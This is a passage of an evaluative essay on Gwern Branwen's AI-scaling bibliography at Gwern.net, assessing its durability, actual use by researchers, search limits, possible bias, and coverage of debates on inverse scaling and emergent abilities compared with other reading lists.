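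Branwen harshly criticizes the legal risks the Internet Archive has taken. In March 2020 it made millions of scanned books available without the usual limits on lending, and publishers sued and won. Branwen calls the archive a "single point of failure" and urges people to keep their own copies of anything they find there. Gwern.net has a similar weakness on a smaller scale because one person reviews the snapshots, pays for the server and would have to answer any complaints.

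Hiding the snapshots from search engines makes this worse, because the same settings discourage other archives from copying them. If Gwern.net closed, most of the arXiv papers would still be on arXiv. The greater loss would be blog posts and project pages whose originals are gone, some of which may survive only on Gwern.net and in Branwen's private backups. Branwen expects the site to go offline eventually, and designed Gwtar partly so that other people could take over the pages he most wants to save.

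## How researchers use the collection, and how far it can be relied on

Branwen hopes that other people will one day look after parts of the collection, but there is little public evidence that researchers rely on it now. Searches of arXiv found no papers that cite the scaling list, a tag directory or a PDF hosted on Gwern.net, and no acknowledgements thanking Branwen for the bibliographies. The searches match papers by meaning rather than exact wording, so they could easily have missed one line in a reference list. Citations of *The Scaling Hypothesis* would not show whether researchers use the collection, because a researcher can cite Branwen's argument without having opened the list.

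Citations of Gwern.net probably understate how much researchers use it. Google Scholar indexes PDFs on the site, and a researcher who reads a paper there will cite the paper, not the site. Branwen switched his scans from DjVu, which has smaller files, to PDF so that people could find them through search. He had found none of his DjVu scans on Google Scholar, and Google's main search engine had indexed only about 50 DjVu files on the entire internet.

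### Reading lists and forum discussion

Two groups that wanted to point to an overview of scaling research chose a literature review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, rather than Gwern.net's bibliographies. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), a paper on why scaling laws arise, cites the review. Towards AGI's *Neural Scaling Laws*, a course page with dozens of papers, recommends it along with a database of papers on scaling. The course page does not mention Branwen, though some of the paper titles on it could link to copies on Gwern.net.

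Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, has a machine learning reading list for new employees. In December 2025 the list had no links to Gwern.net, even in its section on scaling. Both reading lists include Jones's paper on Hex, which is also on Branwen's list, but their compilers could have found it in many other ways.

The LessWrong thread where Branwen announced the list is not much help either. Five of its nine comments are by Branwen. Of the other four, only Tom Lieberum's is about the list itself. He thanked Branwen and asked about a missing paper. Two are about a technical fault that had left the post without its link, and in the fourth Jaime Sevilla recommended a database of AI models that he coordinated.

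On GreaterWrong, the announcement has 35 points, while "chinchilla's wild implications", a 2022 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, has 425 points and 129 comments. An essay with a bold thesis naturally attracts more discussion than a bibliography, which people may use for years without writing about it. Still, nobody in the announcement's thread describes using the bibliography for research.

### What is known about readers

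Gwern.net as a whole received more than 900,000 page views in the year to April 2022, but it is much less clear how readers use the annotations.

In 2021 Branwen asked on Twitter whether people had ever clicked one of the search links in the popups, which led to Google, Google Scholar and the Internet Archive, and found it useful. Of the 127 people who answered, 53 (41.7%) said yes. Branwen had hoped for a decisive result, such as 90% saying never. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would put the true figure anywhere from about 33% to 50%. It was not random, and people who follow Branwen on Twitter and answer polls about popups are probably keener users than most.

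Branwen and Achmiz then tried to count clicks on the search links directly. A browser feature that notifies a website when someone follows a link recorded no clicks in more than 8,000 page views, but when Branwen tested it, it registered only one of his 15 clicks. Google Analytics recorded clicks on ordinary external links but none on the search links. Branwen and Achmiz could not tell whether the tracking was broken or nobody was clicking, so Branwen removed the search links as clutter. He later put them back at the bottom of the "similar links" popup, where they take up less room.

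Branwen also doubts that the link bibliographies are widely used, writing "I don't think many people ever bother to use that particular gwern.net feature". He blames their position among a page's metadata, which he thinks no one reads. One reader replied that the bibliographies were a favourite part of the site, and Branwen was delighted.

The collection is harder to search than its size would suggest. Branwen added a Google search box in 2013 and removed it two years later, when only about one page view in 227 involved a search and some of those searches were accidental. He brought it back in April 2024 because the site had grown.

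That November, a reader searched for "Dracula" to find Branwen's discussion of the short story "Suzanne Delage". The only result was the homepage, although scores of pages contain the word. Other searches were just as incomplete, so Branwen removed the search box for good. Its replacement opens a Google search restricted to Gwern.net, but Branwen finds that Google increasingly misses pages too. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a paper is missing from the collection, and anyone who needs to be sure has to look through the tag directories.

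### Is the collection one-sided?

Branwen, an advocate of scaling, chose the list's papers to show smooth improvement, so readers cannot use the list to judge how often performance fails to improve smoothly. He could have found the dozens of smooth curves on the page even if most curves were not smooth.

Branwen shows the same attitude in his note on the 2016 paper about image networks, "wrong, but why?" He may well be right, but he rejects the result before he has an explanation for it.

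Even so, *Machine Learning Scaling* includes work that complicates its message. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (2022) fits curves whose slope changes at one or more points, whereas a simple power law has one slope throughout. Forecasts of a large model from small ones may therefore miss a change of slope that lies beyond the data. In the theory group, Branwen asks whether to expect sudden jumps in ability as networks grow. He points to a discussion of how averaging many separate exponential curves can produce a power law, which would allow smooth overall progress to hide abrupt changes.

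The 'AI scaling' directory is more balanced. It includes the attempt to replicate Chinchilla, a paper on double descent subtitled "Where Bigger Models and More Data Hurt", and one on why methods based on decision trees still beat deep learning on tabular data. It also includes a paper on how weaker programs defeated superhuman Go AIs, and a critical essay by Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of deep learning. Branwen gave a separate entry to the page where Kaplan and colleagues report "a contradiction between our equations" when they extend their scaling laws far beyond the models they had tested, which suggests he was not trying to hide the laws' weak points.

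### Two critical debates

Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, is an obvious test of the collection's coverage. *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 paper by McKenzie and colleagues, presents 11 datasets from a public contest with prize money. It suggests four causes:

- Models repeat memorized text when the prompt tells them to do something else.
- They imitate undesirable patterns in their training data.
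- They solve an easy task that resembles the harder one they were given.
- They follow examples that are correct but misleading.

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues retested the 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters. The original contest had stopped at 280 billion, and the new models had five times as much training compute. As the title suggests, performance can fall with size and then recover, so a decline among smaller models won't necessarily continue.

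The "AI scaling" directory links to the contest's code repository, and another page on Gwern.net links to the winners of its second round. Neither paper has a titled entry in the directory, so a reader would learn of the contest but have to look elsewhere for its results and the later challenge to them.

The debate over emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly, has a similar gap. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps can be a "mirage" caused by harsh scoring. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI gives the example of addition, where the usual metric counts an answer with one wrong digit as completely wrong.

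The effect can be strong. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. If p rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% and then 77%. The model has improved steadily at individual digits, but the score makes it look as though it suddenly learned to add. Schaeffer also produced apparent emergence in an image model by scoring it in a similarly harsh way.

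Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that the arguments against emergence do not convincingly debunk it, and stresses that emergence is hard to predict from the scaling curves of smaller models. Both sides can be partly right. A gradual gain in digit accuracy may explain a jump after the fact, but a forecaster still has to know which underlying quantity to measure.

Branwen has a narrower tag for emergence, with entries up to 2024. It includes the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues that made the case for emergent abilities, but not the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues. The reply is also missing from the titled entries under "AI scaling", though it could be under another tag. If it is missing altogether, bias is an unlikely reason, because Schaeffer and colleagues argue that abilities improve gradually, which suits a collection meant to show smooth scaling.

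### A broader coverage check

The two outside reading lists allow a rougher but wider test. The table shows how many of their scaling papers appear in the "AI scaling" directory, and how many of the rest are on the hand-made list or under the emergence tag. It counts repeated titles once and excludes the course page's separate reinforcement learning group.

| Outside list | Works | In the directory | Only on the list or under emergence | In none of the three |
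|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit, AI scaling section | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Towards AGI, 2022 and earlier | 24 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| Towards AGI, 2023 and 2024 | 33 | 6 | 1 | 26 |

The collection covers the course page's older papers well, with 17 of 24 included, and includes only 7 of the 33 from the two later years. Six of those 33 are about learning rates and arguably do not belong in a scaling bibliography, but excluding them raises the share only to about a quarter.

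Some of the papers missing from the directory matter in practice. "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal", for example, includes the cost of running a model when calculating how large it should be. "Switch Transformers", a well-known paper on models that use only part of their network for each token, is also missing, although Branwen put it on the hand-made list. Some missing papers are probably under other narrow tags. The course page is also a personal selection, so these figures do not measure coverage of the whole field. They do suggest that the collection is more reliable for scaling research up to 2022 than for later work.

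### Databases and systematic reviews

Epoch AI now runs the database that Sevilla recommended in the LessWrong thread. It has fixed fields for each model's parameters, training data and computing power, so researchers can plot how fast training compute has grown, the subject of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Branwen gives such figures only when they interest him. His note on ALIGN, a system that matches images with text, mentions the 1.8 billion training images, but most entries on the list have no numbers. To plot a trend from them, a reader would have to open each paper and find the figures.

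A database of models is less useful for research that does not centre on a notable model. "Learning Curve Theory", which is on Branwen's list, proposes an explanation for the shape of scaling curves, so it does not fit naturally in a table of parameter counts.

A systematic review is suited to other questions, such as what share of published studies found that larger models did worse. Its authors state where they searched, which terms they used and which papers they excluded, so other people can repeat the search and check for missing studies. Branwen states no such rules. If a paper is missing, he may have rejected it, never seen it, or filed it under another tag.

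*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, is probably a better starting point for questions about method. At least seven of its references are on Branwen's list, including the papers by Kaplan and colleagues and by Jones. It also cites a 2004 statistics paper on the problems of fitting power laws, which anyone comparing fitted exponents needs to know about. That paper is neither on the list nor in the "AI scaling" directory.

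Branwen's collection is more useful to a reader who does not yet know what to search for. A researcher interested in speech recognition, for instance, can find papers on acoustic models, multilingual training and learning from unlabelled audio close together on the scaling list, then use the directory to look for later work.
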